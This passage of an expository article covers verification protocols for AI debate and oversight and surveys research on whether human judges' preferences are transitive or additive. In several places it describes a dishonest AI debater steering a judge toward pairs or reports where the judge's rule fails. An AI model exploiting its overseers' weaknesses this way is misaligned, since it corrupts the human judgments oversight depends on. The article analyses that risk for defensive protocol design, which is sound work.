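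The paper's experiment used a small image classifier in place of a judge. The classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit and was right about 59% of the time. The computation took a vote over as many as 67 million six-pixel views, and the verifier needed a median of only 74 to 80 queries at every size. However, the researchers selected images for which the vote was lopsided enough that changing an eighth of the answers would not alter the result. In the median case, about 31% of the answers could change without altering it.

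The classifier also gives the same answer every time, unlike many people. If the judge were inconsistent, the verifier would have to allow some mismatches, which it can do when ε is well above the rate of inconsistency. For example, if the judge departs from their usual answer 1% of the time and ε = 10%, an honest list would produce about 2 mismatches in 200 checks and a dishonest one about 20 or more. The published theorem does not cover this case, but random error seems manageable based on this calculation.

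Systematic error still affects the result. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rewording questions or taking the majority answer from several people, but this may help little against the correlated biases that UK AISI describes.

Robustness, which Li and colleagues show to be a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, still limits which computations the verifier can check. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, avoid this limit by having the oracle digitally sign every answer, so that anyone can confirm an answer is genuine without asking again. This saves the verifier's effort but not the judge's, because Alice can't forge a judge's signature even when she can predict the answer, so someone still has to answer and sign every question in the computation.

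### Oracles that are polynomials

The second protocol of Chen and colleagues allows the computation to be arbitrarily fragile but requires the oracle's answers to be values of a low-degree polynomial *O* over a finite field. Alice builds two polynomials from her record of the computation. The first, *G*, gives the questions, where *G*(*i*) is the *i*th question. The second, *F*, gives the answers, where *F*(*z*) = *O*(*G*(*z*)) for every *z* in the field.

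She commits to both polynomials and proves that the questions and answers they contain lead to the claimed output. The verifier then picks a random number *u* and asks her for *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*). It queries the oracle once, for the value of *O* at *G*(*u*), and accepts only if the result equals *F*(*u*).

One query is enough because if *F* differs from *O*(*G*) anywhere, the two polynomials agree at no more points than their degree. For a computation with a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, that is at most 100 million points. In a field of 2¹²⁸ numbers, a random *u* is one of them with probability about 3 × 10⁻³¹. Alice can no longer reverse one answer without changing the rest, which is why Barbara and colleagues do not expect their method of proof to extend to such oracles.

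But *G*(*u*) is almost never one of the original questions. Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle answers at every point of the field, which a person can't do, for the same reason as in the sum-check protocol. They describe the result as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, and leave protocols for that broader class as an open problem. Transitive and additive judges are natural candidates, because some of their answers determine others and people can understand all the questions.

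### What transitivity would save

A hundred reports make 4,950 pairs. If a judge's preferences follow no pattern, a complete record of them takes one answer per pair. If the preferences are transitive and there are no ties, the record is one of 100! ≈ 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders. A yes-or-no answer can't be guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining orders, and 2⁵²⁴ is smaller than 100!, so any method needs at least 525 answers in the worst case. Merge sort, a common sorting algorithm, never needs more than 573 answers.

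If Alice supplies the ranking, the verifier can confirm it by checking the 99 neighbouring pairs. A million reports would still require 999,999 questions, and checking only a random sample of these pairs does not work. Suppose Alice takes a correct ranking and puts the bottom half above the top half. Only one neighbouring pair is now in the wrong order, so a random sample will almost certainly miss it.

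A better check is to pick a report at random and look for it in the ranking by binary search. The judge compares the report with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the half where it should be, and so on. The report passes if every comparison agrees with its place in Alice's ranking. With a million reports, this takes at most 20 comparisons.

Any two reports that pass their searches are in the right order relative to each other. Their searches diverge at a report that lies between them in the ranking or is one of the two. The judge has placed one of them at or above that report and the other at or below it, so by transitivity the judge would also put the two in Alice's order. If correcting the ranking would require removing more than 2% of the reports, then more than 2% must fail the search, and 100 random searches will expose the problem at least 86% of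 the time. This requires at most 2,000 answers and no opponent.

The protocol saves comparisons by assuming how the judge would answer the ones it skips. If the judge's preferences are circular, Alice's order could pass every search even though the judge would reject it for many of the other pairs. Random errors also accumulate over a search. If each comparison has a 1% chance of error, a correctly placed report fails a 20-step search about 18% of the time, so the verifier would have to repeat comparisons.

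### What additivity would save

Additivity would save much more. Suppose the judge now scores each description on the earlier form, which has ten features at four levels. If the scores follow no pattern, all 1,048,576 must be found separately. If they are additive, 31 numbers determine them all: one score for a baseline report and, for each feature, the three amounts by which the other levels raise or lower that score. For example, a judge who gives the baseline report 40 points, adds 15 for better methods and adds 8 for clearer prose must give 63 to a report with both improvements.

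Once the verifier has these 31 numbers, it has a short formula for every score and no longer has to treat the judge as a black box. It can use the formula to calculate the missing values at points of a finite field, so single-prover methods such as the sum-check protocol apply to any computation that consults this judge about these descriptions.

Noise makes the minimum of 31 questions a poor choice. Suppose the verifier scores the baseline and then changes one feature at a time. To predict the score of a report that differs from the baseline in all ten features, the verifier adds ten of those scores and subtracts the baseline score nine times. If the errors in single scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the prediction's error has a standard deviation of about 19 points. A balanced set of 64 descriptions, in which every pair of levels from two different features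 appears equally often, reduces this to 1.4 points. About twice as many questions make the prediction more than ten times as precise, provided that the scores are additive apart from random error.

### Testing a rule and correcting its exceptions

A verifier should not take additivity on trust, and checking every description would defeat the purpose. In 1990 the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld solved a version of this problem for programs that compute linear functions. In the simplest case, a function *f* assigns 0 or 1 to each string of *n* bits, and strings add bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0. The function is *linear* if

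*f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) for all strings *x* and *y*.

A linear function on 20 bits has 1,048,576 values, but 20 of them determine the rest. The *linearity test* picks strings *x* and *y* at random and checks whether *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*), with addition mod 2, which takes three queries to *f*. If *f* differs from every linear function on at least a fraction ε of the strings, it fails each test with probability at least ε. For ε = 5%, 100 independent tests therefore detect that *f* is not linear more than 99% of the time.

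A function *f* that passes the tests may still be wrong at a particular string, so the verifier needs a second procedure, *self-correction*. Suppose *f* agrees with a linear function *L* on all but 5% of strings, and the verifier needs *L*(*x*) for a string *x* that may be one of the exceptions. It picks a random string *r* and computes *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*). Each of *x* + *r* and *r* is uniformly random on its own, so the result equals *L*(*x*) at least 90% of the time, whatever *x* is. The majority of nine such results is wrong less than one time in a thousand.

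Self-correction would be valuable in a debate, where a dishonest debater looks for the rare question that the judge gets wrong. It never has to rely on the judge's answer to that question, because it uses the judge's answers to random ones.

An additive judge would allow something similar. Suppose the verifier wants to know how much the score of one very smoothly written report would rise with better methods, but the judge may be unreliable on that report. The verifier can draw the other nine features at random, ask the judge for a score with the weaker methods and another with the better methods, and take the difference. If the judge departs from an additive rule on 2% of all descriptions, this difference follows the rule at least 92% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random features and taking the median would remove most of the remaining exceptions.

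The correction restores the rule the judge mostly follows, including any bias in it. If the judge adds ten points for fluent prose to every report, the corrected scores still include those points.

### From finite fields to people

Each query in these tests settles whether two values in a finite field are equal. Human scores are real numbers with errors, and two different rules can give nearly the same score everywhere. Suppose two judges start at the same score, but one's score rises by 0.50 points for each unit of evidence and the other's by 0.51. Over a range of 100 units, they never differ by more than one point. If scores vary by two points from one occasion to the next, a single query can't tell these judges apart, even though the two lines meet at only one point, so the argument that makes one query sufficient for a polynomial oracle fails here.

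Small departures from additivity can also add up. Suppose a report has ten features, which make 45 pairs, and each pair interacts by at most one point. For example, clear prose might add one point less when the methods are weak. An experiment on any single pair would find that additivity is an excellent approximation, but the score of a complete report could be 45 points away from the additive prediction, and an AI system with an incentive to win would look for such reports.

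The mathematician Donald Hyers proved a more encouraging result in 1941. If a function *f* on the real numbers satisfies *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) to within δ for all *x* and *y*, then some exactly additive function lies within δ of *f* everywhere. But the theorem requires approximate additivity for every pair of numbers, and an experimenter can test only a sample of pairs on a bounded scale. People also can't judge the sum of two reports the way a program can evaluate *x* + *y*.

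No protocol appears yet to assume that human judgments are transitive or approximately additive. Li and colleagues say that all earlier theoretical work on debate uses black-box access, and the polynomial oracles of Chen and colleagues have an exact structure that nobody has found in people. A proof for human judges would have to state how far a judge may depart from the assumed rule, on what share of questions, and how much these departures can change the verdict when an AI system chooses the questions.

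## How can structure be tested when answers are noisy?

Psychologists can check whether judgments are transitive or additive using only a record of comparisons, such as "report A is better than report B". The theory behind these checks, *representational measurement*, treats a numerical scale as a summary of comparisons. Researchers can justifiably use the scale if the comparisons satisfy certain conditions, called *axioms*. *Foundations of Measurement* (Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, 1971) contains proofs that connect different kinds of scale to their axioms.

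The theory answered an objection from 1940, when a majority of a British scientific commission declared fundamental measurement in psychology impossible because nobody could combine sensations the way physicists add lengths, by laying rods end to end. In *Measurement* (1986), Narens and Luce describe how later theorists got around the problem. A judge can compare reports that differ in both clarity and rigour, and such comparisons can be enough for fundamental measurement, even though nobody can add the clarity of one report to that of another.

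### Ordinal and additive scales

An *ordinal scale* gives better reports higher numbers. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes name two axioms for the underlying order: the judge can compare any two reports, possibly calling them equal, and "at least as good as" is transitive. For a finite set of reports, these two axioms are enough for such a scale to exist. The numbers represent only the order, so three reports numbered 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be numbered 1, 2 and 100. A verifier could therefore use the scale to check a ranking but not a sum. Luce and Narens (1981) call such scales "far too weak to be useful for measurement".

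In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed *conjoint measurement*, which can test whether judgments fit an additive scale. For example, a judge might rank reports that vary in rigour and clarity. The ranking fits an additive scale if each level of rigour and each level of clarity can be given a number such that reports with higher sums rank higher.

The first axiom is *independence*, which here has nothing to do with statistical independence. If a rigorous report beats a sloppy one when both are clear, it must also beat it when both are unclear, and the same must hold with the features swapped. The second is *double cancellation*, which is easiest to see in an example. Here are the scores that one judge gives to nine reports:

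| First judge | Low clarity | Medium clarity | High clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rigour | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Medium rigour | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| High rigour | 10 | 20 | 50 |

A second judge gives the same scores, except that the 5 and the 10 have changed places:

| Second judge | Low clarity | Medium clarity | High clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rigour | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Medium rigour | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| High rigour | 5 | 20 | 50 |

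The first judge scores each report by multiplying a number for rigour (1, 3 or 10) by a number for clarity (1, 2 or 5). These scores are not additive, because raising clarity from low to medium adds one point to a report with low rigour and ten points to a report with high rigour. But their logarithms are additive, and taking logarithms does not change the order of the reports. Conjoint measurement uses only that order, so this judge passes.

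The second judge satisfies independence, since the scores still rise along every row and down every column. Now write *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ for the values of low, medium and high rigour, and *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃ for those of clarity. If the judge were additive, two of the comparisons would imply a third:

- Medium rigour with low clarity (3) beats low rigour with medium clarity (2), so *r*₂ + *c*₁ > *r*₁ + *c*₂.
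- High rigour with medium clarity (20) beats medium rigour with high clarity (15), so *r*₃ + *c*₂ > *r*₂ + *c*₃.
- Adding these and cancelling *r*₂ and *c*₂ gives *r*₃ + *c*₁ > *r*₁ + *c*₃, so high rigour with low clarity should beat low rigour with high clarity.

The second judge scores these last two reports 5 and 10, which is the wrong order. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this, because the contradiction depends only on their order.

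Double cancellation is a weak test on a table this small. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine reports without ties. More rigour and more clarity always help in only 42 of them, and 36 of those 42 are additive. So a judge who passes independence would pass double cancellation most of the time even if the rest of the ranking were arbitrary. Larger tables test more but also add further cancellation conditions. A researcher can check them all at once with a computer search for values that satisfy every observed inequality.

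The general theorems also need axioms that no finite experiment can refute. The *Archimedean* axiom requires that enough small improvements add up to more than any large one. Luce and Suppes describe it as "not directly testable", since a million steps might be enough where a thousand fall short. *Solvability* requires that, for the judge, some level of clarity exactly compensates for a given loss of rigour. An experimenter who finds no such level might still find one on a finer scale. A verifier who uses a fixed form with four levels per feature needs neither axiom, because only those levels need values.

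### Restating transitivity for probabilities

The second judge might reverse the 5 and the 10 when scoring the reports again, in which case the violation was only a slip. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober call the general difficulty "Luce's challenge" in *Transitivity of Preferences*. Researchers have to restate an axiom about fixed answers as a claim about probabilities, then find a statistical test suited to that claim.

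Write *p*(A, B) for the probability that a judge picks A over B. *Stochastic transitivity* comes in three forms. Each applies when *p*(A, B) and *p*(B, C) are both at least 1/2, and each sets a minimum for *p*(A, C):

| Form | Minimum for *p*(A, C) | Minimum if *p*(A, B) = 0.7 and *p*(B, C) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | the smaller of the two | 0.7 |
| Strong | the larger of the two | 0.8 |

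Some researchers use a slightly stricter version of the moderate form. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), for instance, requires *p*(A, C) to exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal.

The weak form requires only that the judge's majority answers form a ranking, whether the majorities are 51% or 99%. The strong form requires much more. According to *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, Tversky and Russo showed that it is equivalent to a kind of context independence: if A does at least as well against C as B does, then A also does at least as well as B against any other report D. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that, under the strong form, the error in the estimated choice probabilities shrinks as the number of items grows, but that the moderate and weak forms do not permit meaningful estimates. A verifier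 who wants to predict how often a judge will give an answer, not just which answer is more common, would therefore want the strong form.

### A cycle from a transitive judge

Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, because the judge picks A over C only 40% of the time. Yet the judge may have a transitive ranking at every moment. Over 15 days, the judge might hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB on four days, and each of ACB, BAC and CBA on one day. The judge would then rank A above B on nine of the 15 days, or 60%, and would rank B above C and C above A equally often.

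The *mixture model*, also called the random-preference model, describes judges like this one. Each answer comes from a ranking drawn at random with fixed probabilities, so *p*(A, B) is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of an academic adviser who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's lecture. Because she lectures in three different buildings, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A two thirds of the time each, even though she ranks the places by distance every time.

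The model still rules some patterns out. If A ranks above B with probability *p*(A, B) and B above C with probability *p*(B, C), both must be true with probability at least *p*(A, B) + *p*(B, C) − 1. Whenever both are true, A ranks above C. This gives the *triangle inequality*:

*p*(A, B) + *p*(B, C) − *p*(A, C) ≤ 1.

For the 60% cycle, the left side is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, so the cycle is allowed. With 70% majorities, it would be 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

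Choices can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a second adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The triangle inequality requires at least 80% for the last pair. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) note in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that neither condition implies the other.

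Regenwetter and colleagues recommend the mixture model because they want to know whether a person's preferences are transitive. But a verifier who relies on majority answers needs weak stochastic transitivity, because without it those answers can form a cycle. If Alice submits a ranking of the three reports in the 60% cycle, the majority will contradict her on at least one pair, whichever ranking she chooses, even though the judge was transitive every day. The same thing can happen in a pool of judges who each have a stable ranking but disagree with one another, which is the Condorcet paradox of voting theory. A protocol that could rely only on the mixture model would have to take all its comparisons from one judge before that judge's ranking changes.

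### Luce's choice axiom and the Bradley–Terry model

A stronger assumption produces an actual scale. Let *p*_T(*i*) be the probability that a judge picks report *i* from a set *T*, and let *S* be a smaller set within *T*. *Luce's choice axiom* (1959) states that

*p*_S(*i*) = *p*_T(*i*) / Σ_{k∈S} *p*_T(*k*).

In other words, removing some reports leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. If a judge choosing among A, B and C picks them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then the judge must pick A over B two thirds of the time when C is removed.

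In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Hamilton, Tawn and Firth show that the axiom holds exactly when each report has a positive weight π and the judge picks reports in proportion to their weights. For pairs, this is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

*p*(A, B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

If A, B and C have weights of 6, 3 and 1, the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B, 3 to 1 for B over C, and 6 to 1 for A over C. The odds multiply along a chain, so their logarithms add. For 100 reports, 99 ratios of weights determine all 4,950 choice probabilities, a saving that would be useful to a verifier.

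The model implies strong stochastic transitivity and also requires a cycle to be as likely as its reverse. In the 60% example, if the three answers are independent, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A has probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and the reverse cycle has probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so no weights can reproduce these probabilities. Hamilton and colleagues list chess ratings, wine tasting and the development of language models among the model's uses.

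### Testing all the inequalities together

Counting cycles is a poor way to measure how far a judge is from transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues describe 102 items in perfect order except for one reversed pair. The reversal creates one cycle if the two items are two places apart, but 100 if they are the first and the last. Cycles also arise easily by chance. A judge who compares three items by flipping a coin for each pair will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. In a commentary on the paper *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) make the related objection that its numerical "index of intransitivity" has no quantitative model of choice behind it.

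An *order-constrained test* uses all the inequalities that a condition implies. It finds the permitted probabilities that make the observed answers most likely, then measures how much better the answers fit without the restrictions. Suppose a judge answers each of three questions 20 times and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A 12 times each. The unrestricted estimates are all 0.6. Weak stochastic transitivity requires lowering one of them to 0.5, which makes the answers only about 1.5 times less likely. A judge with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 satisfies the condition but would produce a discrepancy at least this large about 9% of the time. A judge with probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.5 also satisfies it and would do so about 25% of the time. The cycle is therefore not good evidence against the condition. With the same proportions, about 80 answers per question would be needed to bring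 this rate below the usual 5% threshold for every judge who satisfies the condition.

Standard significance thresholds are wrong here because the best permitted estimate lies on the edge of the permitted region, and the correct threshold depends on the shape of that region. A later reanalysis of Amos Tversky's famous 1969 experiment used a suitable threshold and found only one significant violation. Testing each pair separately also raises the chance of a false alarm with every extra test.

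The companion paper by Regenwetter's group, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), shows how restrictive the mixture model is. With three options, the model's triangle inequalities permit two thirds of all possible combinations of choice probabilities, while weak stochastic transitivity permits three quarters. With five options, the triangle inequalities permit only about 5%. But they are a complete test only up to five options. A complete test requires 87,472 inequalities for seven options and at least 488 million for eight, so nobody can test the model this way on a hundred reports.

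Rejecting the mixture model would not prove that a judge is intransitive, because the test also assumes that repeated answers are independent and that their probabilities stay fixed, which researchers dispute. In most experiments people have to choose one option, so the test also assumes that they are never indifferent. Failing to reject the model may only mean that there were too few answers. With enough answers, a test will reject a condition that is almost true. At 10,000 answers per question, even a cycle with majorities of 51% is significant, although it would rarely matter to a verifier.

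Song and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing 20 language models, whose choice probabilities researchers can read directly. They found substantial violations of transitivity in many of the models. A developer who trains a model to stand in for a human judge would need to check the model as well as the human.

### Separating errors from preferences

Choice probabilities don't show which answers occurred together. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, gives an example with 100 blocks of questions, each containing all three pairs. In 66 blocks, a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the other 34, the person's preferences are all reversed. Every block is intransitive, but the triangle inequality holds because 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which is below the limit of 1.

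Birnbaum's alternative is the *true-and-error model*. A judge has one true set of preferences within a block, possibly intransitive, and each answer contradicts those preferences with some error probability *e* below 1/2. Errors are independent, and *e* can differ between questions. To estimate *e*, the experimenter asks each question twice in the same block. The two answers differ when exactly one is an error, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If a judge reverses 18% of answers, *e* is 0.1.

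A model of response errors gives a baseline for the number of cycles to expect from a transitive judge. Suppose the true ranking is ABC and each answer independently has an error probability of 0.1. An error only on A versus C produces a cycle with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and errors on both other pairs produce the reverse cycle with probability 0.009. A perfectly transitive judge would therefore produce cycles in 9% of blocks. The experimenter can fit the model with and without true cycles to test whether they are needed to explain the data.

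In one of Birnbaum's hypothetical data sets, a judge gives the same cyclic pattern of answers in 71 of 200 blocks. The choice probabilities satisfy the triangle inequality, so a test based on them would not detect a violation of transitivity. The true-and-error model fits the frequencies of the eight possible answer patterns well, but only if the judge truly has the cyclic preference in about 66% of blocks. No version of the model that allows only transitive preferences fits.

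The model assumes that judges answer afresh each time. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, the reversals understate the error rate, and ordinary slips can look like true cycles. The model also may not fit if a judge's preferences change in the middle of a block. It can separate random error from intransitivity, but it cannot detect systematic error, because a "true" preference is only what the judge would say without random error. For example, a judge who overrates fluent prose on both occasions shows no reversal, so the model counts the bias as part of the judge's true preference.

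### Good fit is not enough

A model can fit well even if its axioms are false. Louis Thurstone's model, which predates the Bradley–Terry model, uses a normal curve to convert differences in strength into choice probabilities. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well, although only Bradley–Terry satisfies Luce's choice axiom for sets of every size. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 91.1%. Even if the first two probabilities were known exactly, it would take about 2,800 comparisons of A and C to reduce the standard error to half the difference between the predictions. Yet that difference is almost seven times the tolerance of 1/600 in the doubly-efficient debate protocol with *K* = 1.

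Psychometricians have a similar dispute about the Rasch model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry that they use to score tests. *Measurement Theory* describes a debate over whether using the model counts as measurement, in which some critics argue that conjoint measurement provides a firmer foundation.

No additive formula can put all 36 pairs of reports in the second judge's table in the right order. If a researcher replaces the scores with ranks from 1 to 9 and fits an additive formula, it explains 94% of the variance, which would satisfy most researchers, and orders 34 of the pairs correctly. A verifier should care about the other two because a debater who knows the judge well can steer the debate to a pair that the formula gets wrong.

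## Are people's preferences transitive?

Most people choose as if their preferences were transitive, apart from random error. But researchers looking for cycles have designed sets of options for which between a third and a half of people seem to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Debaters influence what a judge compares, so they could look for such options too.

The mathematician Kenneth May described an early example in 1954. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. One was the most intelligent and the plainest, another was the best looking and the poorest, and the third was the richest and the least intelligent. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If everyone had flipped a coin for each pair, only about eight students would have produced this cycle. Each partner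 beats the next one in the cycle on two of the three qualities, so anyone who picks whichever partner wins on more qualities will choose in a circle.

### Comparing options one attribute at a time

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes another way to create a cycle. An employer cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by no more than 3 points, the employer treats them as equally bright and picks the more experienced one. Suppose there are three applicants:

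| Applicant | IQ score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 122 | 4 |
| Z | 124 | 2 |

X and Y are only 2 points apart, so the employer picks X, who has more experience. For the same reason, the employer picks Y over Z. But Z scores 4 points higher than X, too many to ignore, so the employer picks Z over X. Each choice is sensible, but together they form a cycle. Tversky calls this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. The employer considers attributes in order of importance, as in a dictionary, and moves on to the next one when the difference is too small to count.

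Both rules are extreme cases of what Tversky calls the *additive difference model*. A person compares options *x* and *y* on each attribute *i*, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. The person prefers *x* if

Σᵢ φᵢ(*u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ)) > 0,

where *u*ᵢ is the person's score for attribute *i* and φᵢ is an increasing function that gives the weight of a difference. For the employer, φ for intelligence is zero up to 3 points. For someone who counts wins, φ is the same for every difference in an option's favour, however large.

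Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this model guarantees transitivity only if every φᵢ is linear, meaning that a difference twice as large always counts twice as much. With two attributes, the two functions must be identical except for a change of unit. When every φᵢ is linear, the model gives the same choices as scoring each option separately and comparing the totals.

A person's preferences can be circular even if they consider every quality. Suppose May's partners get 2 points for being the best on a quality, 1 for second place and 0 for being the worst. Each partner gets 3 points in total, so someone who adds up the points is indifferent. But suppose someone instead counts a 2-point difference as only 1.4 times as much as a 1-point difference. The first partner leads the second by one point on two qualities and trails by two points on the third, for a net advantage of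 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6. The second partner has the same advantage over the third, and the third over the first.

Scoring options separately would avoid such cycles. Tversky expected people to do this more when they see one option at a time, and to compare attribute by attribute when they see the options' attributes side by side. He compared these to political campaigns in which each candidate presents a whole programme and campaigns in which all the candidates address each issue in turn. He did not test the idea, but if he was right, the layout of a comparison could affect whether a judge's preferences are transitive.

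### Tversky's experiments

According to Tversky, earlier experiments, including May's, had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that majority answers form a ranking. He therefore designed five gambles to produce a violation. They ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, with the chance rising by 1/24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step. Cards showed each prize as a number but each chance as a sector of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to see. Tversky predicted that people would choose the gamble with the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the one with the better chance when comparing the first and last.

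Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them compared every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. The first participant preferred the bigger prize in 75%, 85%, 80% and 85% of choices between neighbours, but chose the first gamble over the last only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky judged five of the violations statistically significant. One participant described using almost exactly the predicted rule but, when asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

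Tversky's second experiment was more like judging reports. He asked 36 undergraduates which of two college applicants they would admit, based on percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He kept 15 of them, estimated how large a difference in intellectual ability each one tended to overlook, and used that threshold to design new applicants. About 31% of triples were then intransitive, compared with the 20% he expected from transitive people who make errors. None of the students had noticed this. One who saw the record said there must have been a mistake, but later called the rule a reasonable way to choose.

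Screening does not undermine the evidence that a particular person was intransitive. But it prevents these experiments from showing how common such people are.

### Did the cycles come from changing preferences?

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne published the reanalysis in which only one of Tversky's violations of transitivity in choices between gambles was statistically significant. It had little influence. Regenwetter and colleagues found that fewer than 25 papers had cited it over a period in which more than 600 cited Tversky. They also mention a later Bayesian analysis that favoured Tversky's conclusion, but they object that it left out the mixture model. In that model, each answer comes from a transitive ranking that may change between answers.

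A test of the mixture model on Tversky's data rejected it for only one of the eight participants. It did not reject the model even for the first participant, whose cycle looks strong. Any ranking of five gambles must break a five-step cycle in at least one place, so a person who is always transitive can agree with at most four of the five steps at a time. If the person's ranking changes, the choices can still form a cycle in which every step has an 80% majority. The first participant's five majorities average 82%, close enough to 80% for chance to explain the difference.

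Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened. Each student made 818 choices among three sets of gambles: Tversky's gambles adjusted to 2007 prices, gambles with equal average winnings, and gambles for prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Only one student significantly violated the mixture model, in two of the three sets. In simulations, the test detected 77% of randomly chosen violations. They also reanalysed 107 data sets from earlier studies, including some from May, in which researchers had pooled many people's answers. Only four showed significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

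Birnbaum and others dispute the statistical assumptions behind these tests, but their own experiments mostly led to the same conclusion. They asked each question at least twice and looked for people who repeated the same cyclic pattern. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, 2007) gave Tversky's gambles to hundreds of people and found very few who repeated a cycle. Birnbaum and Schmidt (*Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, 2009) could not reject the hypothesis that every participant was transitive. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fit any lexicographic semiorder, which counts against Tversky's mechanism as a general account of how people choose between gambles.

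Even choices tailored to each person produced only a few intransitive cycles. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) measured how strongly each participant responded to regret and to similarity between options, then built choices that should have produced a cycle for that participant.

Studies that use majority answers as their criterion give less reassuring results. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's gambling task and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. The two sets of results are compatible, because a person whose rankings change can give majority answers that form a cycle without repeating any cycle.

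In *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) compared the rival models using seven earlier data sets and a new experiment with time pressure. Most people's preferences were transitive, but no single model of how their choices varied fit everyone. Some people fit a version of stochastic transitivity and others a mixture of rankings, and people tended to stay in the same category when conditions changed. A verifier could therefore test which model fits a judge and expect it to keep fitting, at least across similar tasks.

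### Cycles that random error does not explain

Even a perfect judge should sometimes give cyclic answers when asked which of two options is more likely to turn out better. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, imagine a fund manager who wants whichever of two portfolios will probably earn more. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. Portfolio B always yields $3 million. Portfolio C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. If the returns are independent, A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 5/9. The same could happen with research reports of uncertain quality, so a protocol that asks which of two reports is more likely to be better can't rely on transitivity.

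Butler and Pogrebna used this paradox as a starting point for 11 sets of three gambles, one of them a control. They had 100 students at the University of Warwick compare the gambles in pairs, for real money, and later repeat the task. In the ten main sets, people chose in a circle 26.5% of the time on average. The most effective set was:

| Gamble | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15 with probability 2/3, otherwise £3 | £11.00 |
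| Y | £10 for certain | £10.00 |
| Z | £27 with probability 1/3, otherwise £5 | £12.33 |

Over both rounds, students chose Y over X 71.5% of the time, Z over Y 64.5% of the time, and X over Z 73% of the time. The choices of 59 of the 100 students were cyclic in the first round, and those of 60 were in the second. If each answer had come from an independently drawn transitive ranking, at most a third of students should have made cyclic choices. Consistent students also produced more cycles than inconsistent ones, the opposite of what one would expect if cycles were mistakes.

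*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) is more cautious about the same data. Using a true-and-error model, Birnbaum found convincing cycles in three of the 11 sets, for an estimated 51%, 38% and 34% of students. The average over all 11 was 18%, still more than similar studies had found.

The highest estimate is the least secure, because the model fits that set poorly. Between the two rounds of pairwise choices, students ranked all three gambles, which forced their answers to be transitive. Afterwards, 33 students abandoned the main cyclic pattern and only 13 adopted it. The model can't explain this imbalance because it assumes that true preferences stay the same between rounds. The other two sets don't have this problem.

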